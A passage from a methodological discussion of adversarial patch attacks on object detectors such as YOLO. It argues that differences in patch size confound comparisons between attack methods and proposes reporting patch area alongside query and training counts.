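A larger patch hides more of the object and gives training more pixels to adjust, so it can make up for a weaker method. Suppose method A covers 5% of each person and lowers mAP to 40, while method B covers 10% and lowers it to 30. If a plain grey patch lowers mAP to 60 at the smaller size and 50 at the larger one, each trained pattern lowers it by a further 20 points, and B's 10-point lead comes entirely from hiding more of each person. Subtracting the grey patch's effect doesn't fully correct for size, though, because B also had more pixels to adjust.

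Even papers from the same research group use different patch sizes. Bayer and colleagues test patches whose side is 75% of the shorter side of the person's box, which cover 22.5% of a 100 × 250 pixel box. The main tests in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* use 50%, which covers 10% of the same box, and further tests use 25% and 75%. At the 50% size, grey patches alone lowered the ordinary YOLOv10's AP from 59 to 52, although each person had only a 50% chance of getting one.

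The patches in *IPG* are even larger, filling 25% to 30% of the image. Lee and colleagues give no plain-patch result for comparison, so some of their 60% and 67% success rates may come from the patch's size. In *AdvDenoise*, Li and colleagues chose the region that best suited each competing method instead of using one region for all, so differences in region or area could account for part of the 26-point lead over AdvPatch.

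The patch size used in training also matters, but it's less clear which size works better. Huang and colleagues write in the text of their paper that the smaller patch lowers mAP faster, but in the caption to the same results they write that a larger one does.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports patch area alongside success for PatchBandit, an attack that queries its target and can enlarge the patch as it goes. Because the attack relies on these queries, the paper doesn't test transfer, but its way of reporting results would also suit transfer studies. It multiplies the median number of queries by the fraction of the area covered to get a combined score, where lower is better, so 400 queries with a 4% patch give 16, and 200 queries with a 10% patch give 20. On the transformer detector YOLOS, a fixed-size version had the lowest combined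 score but used a larger patch. Since the combined score can favour a bigger patch, readers also need the query count and the area.

An equivalent test for transfer would train each method at several patch sizes and report the number of passes and the held-out score at each size. Readers could then see how large an ordinary patch must be to match the new technique. If AdvPatch at 10% of the box does as well as an ensemble patch at 7%, the ensemble needs 3 percentage points less area, and readers could use the number of passes to see how much compute that reduction took.
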